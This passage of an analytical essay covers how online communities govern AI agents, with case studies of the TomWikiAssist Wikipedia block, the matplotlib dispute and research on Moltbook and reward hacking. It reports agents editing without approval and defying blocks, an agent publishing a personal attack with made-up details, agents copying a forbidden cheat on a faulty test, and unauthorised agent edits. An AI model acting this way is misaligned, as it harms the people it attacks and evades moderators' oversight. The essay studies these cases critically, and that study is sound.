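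A better reply is to apply these rules to parties that are not anonymous, such as companies. A regulator can test a company's chatbot by talking to it, without asking who any user is. AB 1609 and the EU's duty on providers therefore largely avoid the anonymity problem. The problem remains for laws that apply to individual accounts, and such a law would be needed to reach an undeclared agent on a forum.

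Platforms can handle such cases more gently than prosecutors. A forum can restrict a suspected account until its owner passes a check. An owner who refuses loses the account but stays anonymous. That could still silence the politician's critic for a week before the referendum. Lamo and Calo suggest penalties for people who falsely report someone as a bot to silence them, and a way for people to prove they are human without giving a name.

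### Proof of a person without a name

A personhood credential is meant to provide that proof. It shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Designs differ, but one version would work like this:

1. Dana visits an issuer, such as a passport office, which checks that she is a person and hasn't already received a credential.
2. Her phone creates a long secret number. The issuer signs it in a sealed form, without seeing the number itself.
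3. When she joins a forum, her phone combines the secret with the forum's name to produce a code. It also produces a mathematical proof that the code comes from a secret with a valid signature.
4. The forum checks the proof and stores the code. It never learns the secret or Dana's name.

In symbols, code = *f*(secret, forum), where *f* is a function that is impractical to reverse. If Dana tries to open a second account on the same forum, her phone produces the same code, and the forum detects the duplicate. She gets a different code on another forum, so the two forums can't track her by comparing records. The issuer knows that Dana has a credential but can't tell where she uses it.

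This reduces *m*, the number of accounts per person in the earlier posting-limit formula *k* × *m*, to one. A forum can also enforce a ban without knowing whom it banned. Dana could lend her credential to an agent that says it is an AI. The council from the first section could then give each resident one slot, and a resident's agent could use it without revealing the resident's name.

But people can sell their credentials. At $20 each, an operator could buy 500 for $10,000, which is a lot for a prankster but very little for a political campaign. The issuer also becomes powerful, since anyone it turns away may be unable to speak on sites that require a credential. People without a passport or a suitable phone would probably have the most trouble getting one. Using several independent issuers would reduce each issuer's power, but one person could then collect a credential from each.

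Credentials also only partly answer Lamo and Calo's objection. The accused critic can use one to prove that a person is behind the account, but so can the operator of a hidden agent. A disclosure law depends on who produces the posts, which no credential can establish. Lamo and Calo also point out that a prosecutor does not have to accept the word of a platform or another third party. To protect the critic, a legislature would have to make a valid credential a complete defence. Some operators of hidden agents would then escape liability, though each would be limited to one account per site.

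### Honest agents are caught first

The Assembly committee conceded that "bad actors likely would not disclose that they are a bot". It hoped that honest disclosures would teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. This may happen, but disclosure can also make people less careful about accounts that don't identify themselves as bots.

Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 accounts belong to AI agents. Without labels, a sensible reader would give any account a 10% chance of being an agent. If 60 agents then identify themselves, 40 remain among the 940 unlabelled accounts, or about 4%. Readers now have good reason to be less suspicious of unlabelled accounts, so the 40 hidden agents gain credibility because the other 60 were honest. The hidden agents are also more likely than the declared ones to have bad intentions.

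Any restriction on AI agents that declare themselves gives operators more reason to hide them. Suppose labelling an AI persona loses it 30% of its audience. If the platform catches 20% of unlabelled personas and cuts their audience by 80%, an unlabelled persona loses an average of 16%, so an operator who cares only about reach won't label it. The platform would have to catch more than 37.5% of unlabelled personas to make labelling the better choice. Perplexity had a similar reason not to identify its Comet agent, since Amazon wanted to recognise it in order to block it.

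A disclosure rule is still useful against agents that hide. Moderators who catch one can remove it for lying about what it is, without showing that its arguments misled anybody. They also don't need to catch every hidden agent if operators gain something by declaring theirs. Wikipedia lets approved bots edit at speeds that would get an ordinary account into trouble, and X's Community Notes lets declared AI writers write more notes as their record improves. A forum could likewise let declared agents post summaries or answer routine questions, and take that permission away from any operator it caught running a hidden one.

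## Complaints and penalties when the member is an agent

Taking away a permission works as a penalty only if somebody minds losing it. In most online communities, moderators can delete a post, criticise a member in public or block an account, but they can't fine anyone. These mild measures work well on people because they have put time into their accounts, dislike looking foolish and expect others to remember what they did. An agent may have none of these reasons to behave, although its operator usually has all of them.

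### What a penalty costs an agent

Suppose a forum member has put 100 hours into an account, and moderators catch one violation in five and block the offender. The member then loses an expected 20 hours per violation. If an operator can set up a new account for an agent in five minutes, the operator's expected loss is one minute. Stricter policing adds little to that loss, because the operator would lose only five minutes per violation even if moderators caught every one.

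Forums can make a blocked account harder to replace by making newcomers wait, say for 30 days, before they may start a thread. This penalizes a person who wants to join a discussion now, but an agent's operator can open spare accounts in advance. If moderators block the agent's account every three days on average, about ten spares at different stages of the wait are enough to replace each one.

A block still stops the account from posting, which is enough if the operator gives up or never meant any harm. But it gives the agent no reason to act differently next time.

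Public criticism teaches people because it is unpleasant and they remember it. An agent can write a fluent apology and then repeat the mistake after a restart, unless it saved the correction in its notes or the operator added it to the instructions. A saved correction can work better on agents than on people, because an operator can correct fifty agents by changing one line of their instructions, where moderators would need fifty conversations to do the same with people.

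People's reputations last because it is hard for them to change identity. An operator can rename an agent with a bad reputation in minutes, or switch a trusted agent to a cheaper model and keep the name. An account's record is therefore a weaker predictor of an agent's behavior than of a person's. The operator's record is a better guide, since the operator chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides whether to read the output.

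### TomWikiAssist

Wikipedia's editors had to deal with most of this in March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an account of that name began editing in the first week of the month, mainly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created several articles, including ones on constitutional AI (a training method) and Long Bets (a site for public wagers about the future). In The Wikipedian's view, the Long Bets article was good enough to pass a casual review but not an expert one.

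On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and one of them left a standard warning. The agent soon replied that it was an AI built on Anthropic's Claude, and it added a notice to its user page taking responsibility for the accuracy of its edits. In *Being Flagged*, a post on its own blog, the agent agreed that it should have disclosed from the start that it was an AI (TomWikiAssist, 2026). It also claimed that it had checked its citations against scholarly databases and that its real errors were things like wrong years.

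An editor tried to halt the agent. Then an administrator called Chaotic Enby blocked the account for running a bot without approval.

A few days later, Chaotic Enby asked on the agent's talk page what the agent had been for. Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk pages, and the agent answered at length, volunteering its operator's full name. It said that the operator had set a general direction, that it had picked the articles itself, and that the operator had not reviewed the edits before they went live.

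After an editor again tried to halt it, the agent posted a complaint citing three of Wikipedia's rules. It said the editor had broken the civility rule by calling it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and the harassment rule by trying to halt it, which it described as "targeted interference with a contributor's ability to participate". It also said that requests for its operator's identity broke the rule against personal attacks because they were an attack on a private individual. The block kept it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one for it. In response, an administrator revoked its access to the talk page.

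The agent responded to the block in *The Interrogation*, a post of 12 March (TomWikiAssist, 2026). It called the block "Fair" but objected that editors had barely discussed the edits and had asked who was behind them instead. The Wikipedian points out that the post left out the conduct complaint. The agent also wrote about the affair on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where another agent offered sympathetic advice.

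The operator, Bryan Jacobs, gave his side later that month to 404 Media, the outlet that published *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Jacobs was chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. According to the summary of the interview in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), he thought Wikipedia was missing important things and the agent could probably do a decent job of adding them. He called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who he was. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* adds that he thought the editors seemed "quite disoriented and terrified".

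Jacobs also said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the blog posts are poor evidence of what an agent does when nobody is directing it. He may also have influenced the complaint, though nobody has shown that he did.

Some editors suspected a hoax by a person pretending to be an agent. One of them said this made no meaningful difference to how Wikipedia should proceed. That is right about the block, since an unapproved bot and a person imitating one cause the same trouble. But it is less clearly right about the complaint, because if it was a hoax, someone had insulted a person.

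### Whom the three rules protect

The civility rule protects the target of an insult and keeps a discussion pleasant enough for others to stay. There is no good evidence that "clanker" hurt the agent, and Jacobs was not the target, so the other people who read the talk page are a better reason to apply the rule. Editors who get used to abusing suspected machines will also sooner or later abuse a person whose prose only looks machine-made, and the earlier arithmetic on false accusations suggests that this would happen quite often. So the editor probably should have avoided the word.

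Harassment rules exist because people who feel hounded become frightened or leave. As far as anyone knows, trying to stop a program that is running without permission has neither effect on the program. The attempt to stop this agent also took away nothing it was entitled to, since Wikipedia had never approved it to take part. The operator has a better complaint. According to the agent, an editor asked it to identify its operator's GitHub and LinkedIn profiles, then emailed the account to ask "Is this Bryan?" A person can reasonably find that intrusive, even if he has broken a rule about bots.

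Asking who operates a bot is not a personal attack, since Wikipedia's bot policy requires the bot's user page to identify its operator from the start. The policy exists to give editors someone to talk to, and a Wikipedia username is enough for that. Editors had no similar need for Jacobs's employer or his LinkedIn page. Wikipedia also strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, and this rule protects operators as much as anyone else. In this case the agent revealed the name, and The Wikipedian asks whether any human was responsible for that, and whether it matters if the name was correct. It matters a great deal, because a language model can produce a wrong name as fluently as a right one, and the person it names may have had nothing to do with the account.

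None of the three rules, then, gives the agent much of a claim in its own right, but two of them protect people nearby.

The agent also lacked the usual deterrents to complaining. A person who reports another member spends an evening on it, invites scrutiny of their own conduct and may lose friends. An agent can file a complaint under every rule on the site in a minute, and this one had already lost its account. (In the matplotlib dispute, described in the next section, an agent also took its grievance to a blog.) Editors could address this by hearing an agent's complaint only if its operator signs it. Jacobs would then have had to explain the unapproved bot before editors heard its complaint.

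An agent's report can still be accurate. If an agent notices that an editor has threatened somebody, moderators should look into the threat regardless of who reported it. They can use the report as information without treating the agent as a member with rights.

The agent argued more generally in *The Interrogation* that Wikipedia's talk pages, appeals and noticeboards assume someone who can be reasoned with and who "persists across sessions". This description seems correct, but it supports Chaotic Enby's approach of looking for the human, who does persist, better than it supports giving the agent a hearing.

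### Anthropic's rule against cruelty

Some people think an AI may deserve protection for its own sake, and the developer Anthropic now has a rule to that effect. The version of its *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The clause ends a list of cruel or psychologically harmful conduct, most of which concerns people, such as bullying and encouraging self-harm.

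According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), Anthropic means the rule for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It doesn't apply to ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction or testing.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents the change only as a way to address abusive behaviour towards its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) adds that the company is examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, as exploratory work on "potential model welfare". Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) reports that ending conversations will remain the main way to enforce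 the rule, and that Anthropic hasn't confirmed whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts. The policy's general terms would allow this, since Anthropic may warn, limit or suspend users for any violation.

Nobody knows whether a rule against cruelty to AI models protects anything. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that the researcher Kyle Fish put the chance that a model was conscious at 15% in 2025, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV have rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. But the rule forbids only cruelty that serves no purpose, so users lose almost nothing by obeying it, and even a 1% chance of preventing real suffering might justify it. The main risk is that somebody misjudges what has a purpose and ends a conversation, but the user can start another.

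The same reasoning wouldn't support a right for agents to stay on Wikipedia. Blocking an agent has a purpose, and forbidding blocks would place a heavy burden on the volunteers. Even if a model could suffer, there is no particular reason to think that losing an account would make it suffer.

TomWikiAssist's complaint would therefore probably have failed under Anthropic's rule too, if that rule had been in force in March. One slur isn't sustained cruelty, and the editor who tried to halt the agent had an obvious reason. The policy also governs people who use Anthropic's products, and an editor who comes across a Claude agent on a talk page hasn't agreed to that policy.

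Another part of Anthropic's policy is more useful to a community with an unwanted agent. It makes users responsible for the agents they deploy, including what those agents do through browsers and other connected systems, and it forbids users from getting around other platforms' terms. So an operator who ran an unapproved agent on Wikipedia today might well be breaking both Wikipedia's rules and Anthropic's.

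### Whether agents respond to correction

Moderators prefer a warning to a block because most people who get a warning need no further penalty. TomWikiAssist answered its first warning quickly and changed its user page, but most agents on Moltbook did not respond this way.

Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, compared Moltbook with five Reddit communities on similar subjects, such as philosophy and building computers. The Reddit comments were mostly from 2018 and 2019, and none were later than 2021, so people almost certainly wrote them. The researchers looked for challenges, meaning replies that disputed a comment or asked for evidence, and checked whether the challenged author came back. Authors came back 40.9% of the time on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. The researchers also counted complete corrections, in which the author came back and addressed the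 substance of the problem. Based on a language model's classification, 34.4% of a sample of Reddit challenges ended in a complete correction, compared with four of 1,005 on Moltbook.

Few agents came back, but those that did often wrote corrections. To find out what held the others back, the researchers gave four models the same challenges under different conditions. GPT-5.4 showed signs of a correction in 40.9% of its replies when it could see the criticism, 7.8% when it couldn't, and 7.3% when it instead saw a comment of the same length on a related topic that didn't challenge anything. Seeing the criticism made corrections more common in all four models, while notifying the agent without showing it the criticism had mixed effects. The problem therefore seems to come more from how people set up the agents and the platform than from the models.

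This evidence is about a single site in its first three weeks. The search for challenges was also less precise on Moltbook, where 22% of the replies it found were real challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit. Correcting for that narrows the relative gap, but it remains very large. A person who ignores every reply is only rude, but an agent set up to ignore them can't learn any of the forum's rules from other members. A warning is useless if the agent never reads it, so moderators could make reading replies a condition of letting an agent post.

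Agents do object when others break the rules. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,000 agents during Moltbook's first month, when a token-trading scheme flooded the site with posts containing lines of code. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of these posts, 96% of that day's total. The study found 886 posts about the flood in communities unrelated to trading, and 305 of those posts were complaints. One agent wrote that every other post was spam, with "zero actual conversations".

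Feng and colleagues regard these complaints as enforcement of norms, but the enforcement is weak. The scheme produced about 600,000 posts over the month, or roughly 2,000 for each complaint, and the study doesn't show that any agent stopped because of a complaint. Moltbook's agents seem to respond more to approval. They tended to post more after their most popular post, although this could also happen if that post came early in an agent's history.

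### When one agent's cheating teaches the others

Public penalties are also supposed to teach bystanders. If a forum leaves a member's bad post up with a moderator's reprimand below it, other members learn what not to do. This can backfire when the members are agents.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the answer the faulty test expected, which its instructions forbade. In most of the experiments, agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. The table combines results from separate experiments.

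| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |

Rejection helped, since 34% is much less than 94%. But 34% is still about five times the rate among agents working alone, even though the reviewer let through only one of 172 cheats. Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be true. An accepted cheat works like permission, and agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying it. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method, which is especially tempting when honest code can't pass.

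Vaid notes that people also break rules more readily after seeing others do so. The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures can't be applied directly to a discussion forum. They do suggest that moderators should hide a successful trick when they catch it, rather than label it and leave it up.

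Warnings from honest agents worked better than labels. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat and no warning. With one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, two did. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A forum should therefore state the rule before any agent gets away with breaking it.

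Restarting an agent can also remove a bad habit. Agents that had seen cheating accepted and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen it. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. Human offenders can't start over this cleanly. But a restart presumably removes good lessons as easily as bad ones, so any important correction has to be in the notes.

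### Which penalties must fall on the operator

A penalty deters only if it falls on someone who can lose something. A block should therefore cover all of an operator's accounts and agents and bar the operator from running new ones. If it covers only one account, the operator can open another in five minutes.

Wikipedia's bot policy has another penalty that suits operators: they must repair any damage their bots cause. Unlike a block, this penalty grows with the harm. If each bad edit takes ten minutes to fix, an operator whose agent makes 30 owes five hours of work, and one whose agent makes 3,000 owes 500 hours. Operators may walk away without doing the repairs, but a refundable deposit would make that cost them money. It would give a new operator something to lose, roughly as years of good edits do for an established member. Even a modest deposit would keep out some hobbyists and hardly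 trouble a company, so it makes most sense for agents that post a lot.

Jacobs's largest penalty was probably publicity, since journalists linked him and his firm to a story in which he looked careless. That may well deter other executives, but Wikipedia didn't choose this penalty. It depended on the agent volunteering his name and on his willingness to talk to a reporter, and a community can't plan on either.

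Moderators can still correct the agent directly by telling it about the rule. If it reads the message, it may comply at once. This is worth trying first because it is quick, but is closer to reporting a fault than to punishing anyone.

### When nobody knows who the operator is

On 19 March, days after the TomWikiAssist affair, Wikipedia's administrators received a report about an account called HermeneuticMind. It was making apparently AI-generated edits to various articles, ignoring warnings, and connecting through other people's home internet connections, which hides an account's location. The account became inactive, and an administrator blocked it. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it named no operator. According to ForkLog, the administrator who had blocked TomWikiAssist told reporters that editors had been lucky with such an open agent, because other agents gain by hiding when disclosure leads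 to a ban.

Even a large company can go unidentified for months as the operator of agents that break a site's rules. In October 2026, Willison quoted a statement confirming that "rogue" OpenAI agents had made unauthorised edits to Wikimedia's wikis and sent them heavy traffic. The edits appear to have begun on 12 May, nearly five months earlier. Willison's best guess is that most of the activity came from agents in training for research tasks. If so, probably nobody had told them to edit Wikipedia, and blocking their accounts one at a time would have done little to stop new ones. OpenAI could have stopped them all, but the volunteers had to identify the company before they could ask it to.

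When the operator is hidden, the developer may be the only party who can find them. A company that sells access to a model knows which customer pays for it, and Anthropic's policy lets the company suspend that customer and forbids them to return through another account. A forum could send the developer the text and times of an agent's posts and ask it to act, without learning the operator's name. This would protect the operator's privacy better than having volunteers search for LinkedIn profiles. However, the developer would have to be willing to look, and it would need safeguards against false reports, since someone could use them to get a rival's account suspended. This approach also wouldn't work for an operator who runs a freely available model on their own computer.

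If a community can't find a hidden agent's operator, it can only make the agent's work pointless and delay the operator's next account. Editors can undo everything the agent wrote, under rules like Wikipedia's presumptive removal, and hold every new account's first edits for review. If 100 new accounts arrive in a week and five of them are hidden agents, the other 95 users will also have to wait for approval.

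## Shared rules, separate rules and human-only spaces

Reviewing every new account's first edits treats people and agents alike, but it mostly delays people. A community that dislikes this trade-off can instead write a behaviour-based rule, like Wikipedia's clause on bot-like editing, or require approval before admitting agents, as Wikipedia does with bots. It can also adopt a human-only rule, which closes a space or a task to all AI participants.

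In February 2026, an AI agent encountered a human-only rule in a software project and argued publicly, and rather rudely, that the same rule should apply to everybody.

### The matplotlib dispute

Matplotlib is a free charting library for the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, writes that the project, like many others, was receiving a surge of poor contributions that people had made with coding agents. The maintainers had therefore begun to require that any new code have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

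The project also labels some small, well-described tasks "good first issue" and sets them aside for people who have never contributed before. Shambaugh had noticed a way to make one piece of the code run a little faster. He measured the gain, described the solution and left the task for a beginner. He explained in a follow-up post that this took longer than making the change himself would have.

An account called MJ Rathbun was the first to submit code for the faster version. It was an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer and give it a personality. Shambaugh closed the request, a step he considered routine.

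The agent replied with a link to its own blog and two sentences that Willison (2026) quotes: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent had gone through Shambaugh's contributions to the project, and its blog post of about 1,100 words used them to accuse him of hypocrisy. It claimed that he felt threatened by AI and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom", and it presented some made-up details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed the lessons it had learned, including "Don't accept discrimination quietly".

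Shambaugh replied on the project's page that the maintainers keep some tasks for newcomers, and that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does there. He added that a personal attack like this would normally earn an immediate ban, but that he would hold off because nobody had dealt with such a case before. So the agent got milder treatment than a person would have. It then apologised in the thread and on its blog, and kept submitting code to other projects.

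The maintainers later re-examined the speed-up and decided it was too fragile and varied too much between machines to accept from anyone.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent looked for projects, wrote code and submitted it on a schedule it managed itself. When it reported a comment, the operator usually told it "you respond, dont ask me", according to a copy of Shambaugh's fourth post in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and apologised to Shambaugh if the experiment had harmed him, but never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

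The operator also published the agent's personality file, written in ordinary English. It included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", and its only real rule was "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator couldn't say which lines a model had added or changed.

Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote the post without being told to. Willison, writing before the operator came forward, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but that anyone could also prompt one to do it. The operator's account doesn't settle the matter, because it is anonymous and the operator has a stake in how the post is explained. Whether the agent acted on its own matters little to the closure of the request, because Shambaugh closed it before the agent wrote about him.

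### "Judge the code, not the coder"

This is a good principle for most contributions. People who draw charts don't care who fixed a bug, and Stenberg took much the same view of security reports about curl. But matplotlib's maintainers wanted somebody new to learn how to contribute. They didn't much need the code, which they could have written in less time than the description took, or asked their own agent to write.

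An invented example shows how helping beginners can benefit a project. Suppose a maintainer could make a small fix in one hour, but instead spends two hours writing it up and two more helping a beginner through it. Ten such tasks take 40 hours and produce ten hours' worth of fixes. If one of the ten beginners stays and contributes another 100 hours over the next few years, the project ends up 70 hours ahead. Now suppose agents take all ten tasks, and each submission takes half an hour to review. The maintainers spend 25 hours, including the write-ups, on the same ten hours' worth of fixes. Since no beginner has stayed to contribute more, the project ends up 15 hours behind, even if the code is perfect.

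An expert human who took all ten beginner tasks would do the same damage as an AI that took them. If Shambaugh had asked a veteran programmer to leave the task for a beginner, hardly anyone would have called it prejudice. Who wrote the code mattered here because the project was spending its time on helping that person learn.

A commenter on Shambaugh's blog, John, objected that the maintainers could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code for its performance problems. That might have worked if they had known about the problems then, but it would have hidden the main reason for the closure and invited the agent to come back with a better version. John also pointed out that a person would have been annoyed by the rejection. That is fair, though a beginner would at least have learned something from the review.

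The weakest part of Shambaugh's argument is the claim that teaching is "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". An agent that keeps notes could return to the same project for years and improve, so a maintainer's advice to it might be worthwhile. But it would still have taken a beginner's place. Its operator could also stop it at any time, and MJ Rathbun is no longer active on GitHub, where the project keeps its code.

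If agents do most of the coding, projects may eventually stop needing beginners who can write small fixes by hand. They will probably still need people who know the project well enough to decide what belongs in it, and it isn't obvious how anyone would learn that without doing some of the work.

About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The post was fluent and indignant, which must have helped. The agent also had the advantage of being an identifiable victim, while the beginner who would have taken the task never knew about it and so couldn't complain.

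### Abbott's legal neutrality

The agent's slogan resembles a more careful argument in legal theory. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the law professor Ryan Abbott argues that the law should not discriminate between human and AI behaviour, a principle he calls AI legal neutrality. He thinks people are better off when the law doesn't push work towards whichever of the two does it worse, and he doesn't claim that AI systems have rights.

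Taxes are one of Abbott's main examples. An American employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, so a worker who earns $40,000 costs $43,060. If a machine can do the same job for $42,000, the firm saves money by buying the machine, even though the worker was cheaper before tax. Accidents are another example. If courts hold the maker of a self-driving car to a stricter standard than a human driver, they discourage people from switching to the car even when it crashes less. Abbott would judge both the car and the human driver by whether they drove with reasonable care.

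A neutral forum or software project would apply each rule to people and agents in the same words, but the effects can be very unequal. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* says that the only way to claim a task is to submit code for it, and suggests that an easy task should take a newcomer a few days at most. This works fairly well among people, since they all need roughly that long. An agent can check for new tasks every hour and finish one in minutes. If the project posted 30 beginner tasks and opened them to everyone, a few agents could take them all before any beginner had finished reading the instructions, shutting out the people the rule was meant to help.

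Abbott might agree, since his tax example is also about unequal effects. Payroll tax law favours machines in effect, though not in its wording, because it taxes wages and machines don't earn any. If neutrality means looking at what a rule does to each side, it can support a separate rule for agents as easily as oppose one.

A project could also keep its wording neutral by naming the behaviour it wants. It might reserve beginner tasks for contributors who attend a monthly meeting for newcomers, like the one Matplotlib already holds. This would exclude most agents and most veterans without mentioning either, and would still welcome an agent's operator who came to learn. But it would also exclude a beginner who works in the evenings. A rule that reserves the tasks for human beginners is easier to understand and probably treats fewer people unfairly.

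Neutrality is more useful as a default that a community must justify departing from. Matplotlib can justify its departure on the grounds that an agent doesn't become a member of the team. A shop that admits its own purchasing agent but shuts out a competitor's would find it much harder to name a relevant difference between the two.

### What each kind of rule costs

| Rule | What it assumes | What it costs to enforce | Whom it wrongs when it errs |
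|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | The facts about people behind the rule also hold for agents | Nothing extra per case, but volunteers bear any rise in volume | People whom agents crowd out |
| Behaviour-based rule | Any harm is visible in what an account does | Little, if software can count the behaviour | Unusually active people |
| Approval for AI participants | Operators come forward, and their agents stay as they were in the trial | Volunteers' time for every application and trial | Honest operators, who wait while others skip the queue |
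| Human-only rule | Moderators can tell agents from people, or most agents declare themselves | Little against declared agents, a great deal against hidden ones | People who write like machines or rely on AI tools |

A rule shared by humans and AIs is the easiest to adopt because the community usually has it already. Its errors are also the easiest to overlook, because people don't appeal when a rule lets someone else act before them.

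Matplotlib has a good behaviour-based rule that asks newcomers to wait until the maintainers have accepted or closed their first submission before sending another. The rule is mainly for the newcomer's benefit, but it also stops a new agent from sending forty submissions in an afternoon, without anyone having to establish that it is an agent. It is slightly unfair to a skilled programmer who arrives with three good fixes and has to wait. It also doesn't stop an operator with forty accounts, for the reasons given earlier about caps.

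Approving an agent separately for each project takes a lot of time when it works on many. Suppose an operator wants to offer fixes to 50 projects, and each needs three hours of volunteers' time to run a trial. Together the projects spend 150 hours learning roughly the same thing, and may have to start again when the agent's developer releases a new model. A large firm has the staff to fill in 50 applications, while a hobbyist will give up or not ask. Projects could save most of this time by accepting one another's trials, although an agent that writes good chart code may be incompetent at network security.

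A human-only rule is easier to enforce when agents disclose that they are AI. MJ Rathbun's website described it as an AI agent, so Shambaugh could close its request quickly. If the agent had hidden this, he would have had to study the code for signs of AI and risk wrongly accusing a nervous human beginner.

Whether to exclude agents also depends on what the community loses by refusing their work. Matplotlib gave up a fragile speed-up, while curl would give up fixes for real security holes. A project can therefore sensibly close its beginner tasks to agents but still accept their security reports. Communities rarely have to pick one kind of rule for everything. Wikipedia, for example, uses at least three kinds.

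### Wikipedia's ban on AI-written articles

The English Wikipedia's human-only rule, adopted on 20 March 2026, prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Adair reports that the previous guideline had prohibited only generating new articles from scratch.

Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2, which is consistent with Adair's report of overwhelming support in a discussion with more than 40 editors. By either account, a few dozen people made the decision for an encyclopedia that many thousands edit.

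Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has two exceptions. The 22 March version let editors ask a model to suggest "refinements" to their own writing and use some of them after checking, as long as the model added no content of its own. Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, though according to Quartz they must know the original language well enough to check the result.

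By 27 March, the first exception had narrowed from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", according to the text in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). This weakened the case for someone who writes a clumsy paragraph in their second language and asks a model to reorganise it, which was reasonable under the first wording. Wikipedia's essay on large language models is strict, stating that copyediting and translation "hardly count as exceptions to the ban".

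The rule covers only one task on the site. An approved agent could still repair broken links, while a person who pastes in one paragraph from a chatbot breaks the rule even if no agent was involved.

Editors supported the ban for different reasons. The guideline's stated reason is that AI-generated text often breaks Wikipedia's core content policies. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes editors overwhelmed by a growing number of reports about language models. Chaotic Enby, who proposed the rule and had blocked TomWikiAssist earlier that month, had seen a divided community change its mind, and described "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry" (quoted in Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*). Barkeep49, another influential editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write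 their content.

Some of these reasons may hold for longer than others. If models come to cite sources as reliably as careful editors do, the argument from content policies will weaken, perhaps as quickly as the complaint about junk reports did at curl. Better models would not weaken Barkeep49's reason, but it depends on readers caring who wrote an article, and Barkeep49 only hopes to persuade them to care.

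The German Wikipedia had gone further a month earlier. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that its ban also covers discussion pages, and that editors can permanently block repeat offenders. The ban passed by 208 votes to 108, with more than seven times as many participants as the English discussion. About a third of the voters opposed it, compared with about 5% in the English discussion.

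Banning AI from discussion pages has a different justification. A reader can check an article against its sources without knowing who wrote it, but editors use discussion pages to find out what other editors think. If someone lets a model write their side of an argument, the others may be responding to an opinion that nobody holds. The drawback is that an editor who argues poorly in German can't get a model's help on discussion pages, where they might find it most useful.

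Enforcement still depends mostly on volunteers. Since September 2026, the English Wikipedia's editing software has warned people who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden markings. The warning helps mainly with people who didn't know about the rule.

### How open-source projects differ

Matplotlib's list of unacceptable AI uses now includes external bots or agents that interact directly with the project, whether by submitting code or commenting. It closes AI-generated submissions for beginner tasks in particular, because it wants newcomers who may keep contributing. People may use AI to understand the existing code, get ideas or proofread their comments.

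webpack's *AI Usage Policy*, from a project that makes tools for building websites, is far more permissive. Contributors may use whatever tools they like, but a person must read and review all the generated code and text before asking anyone else to. That person always counts as the author and must be able to answer questions about the work.

Suppose an operator's agent finds a real bug and writes a fix, and the operator studies it until they understand every line. Webpack's rule allows the operator to submit the fix. Matplotlib's rules bar the agent from submitting it and may bar the operator too, because they also prohibit solving problems that a contributor couldn't have solved without AI. This is an odd standard for a project that wants beginners, since there are many problems a beginner can't solve alone. Maintainers also can't tell what a contributor could have done without AI, so the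 rule mainly restrains people who apply it to themselves honestly.

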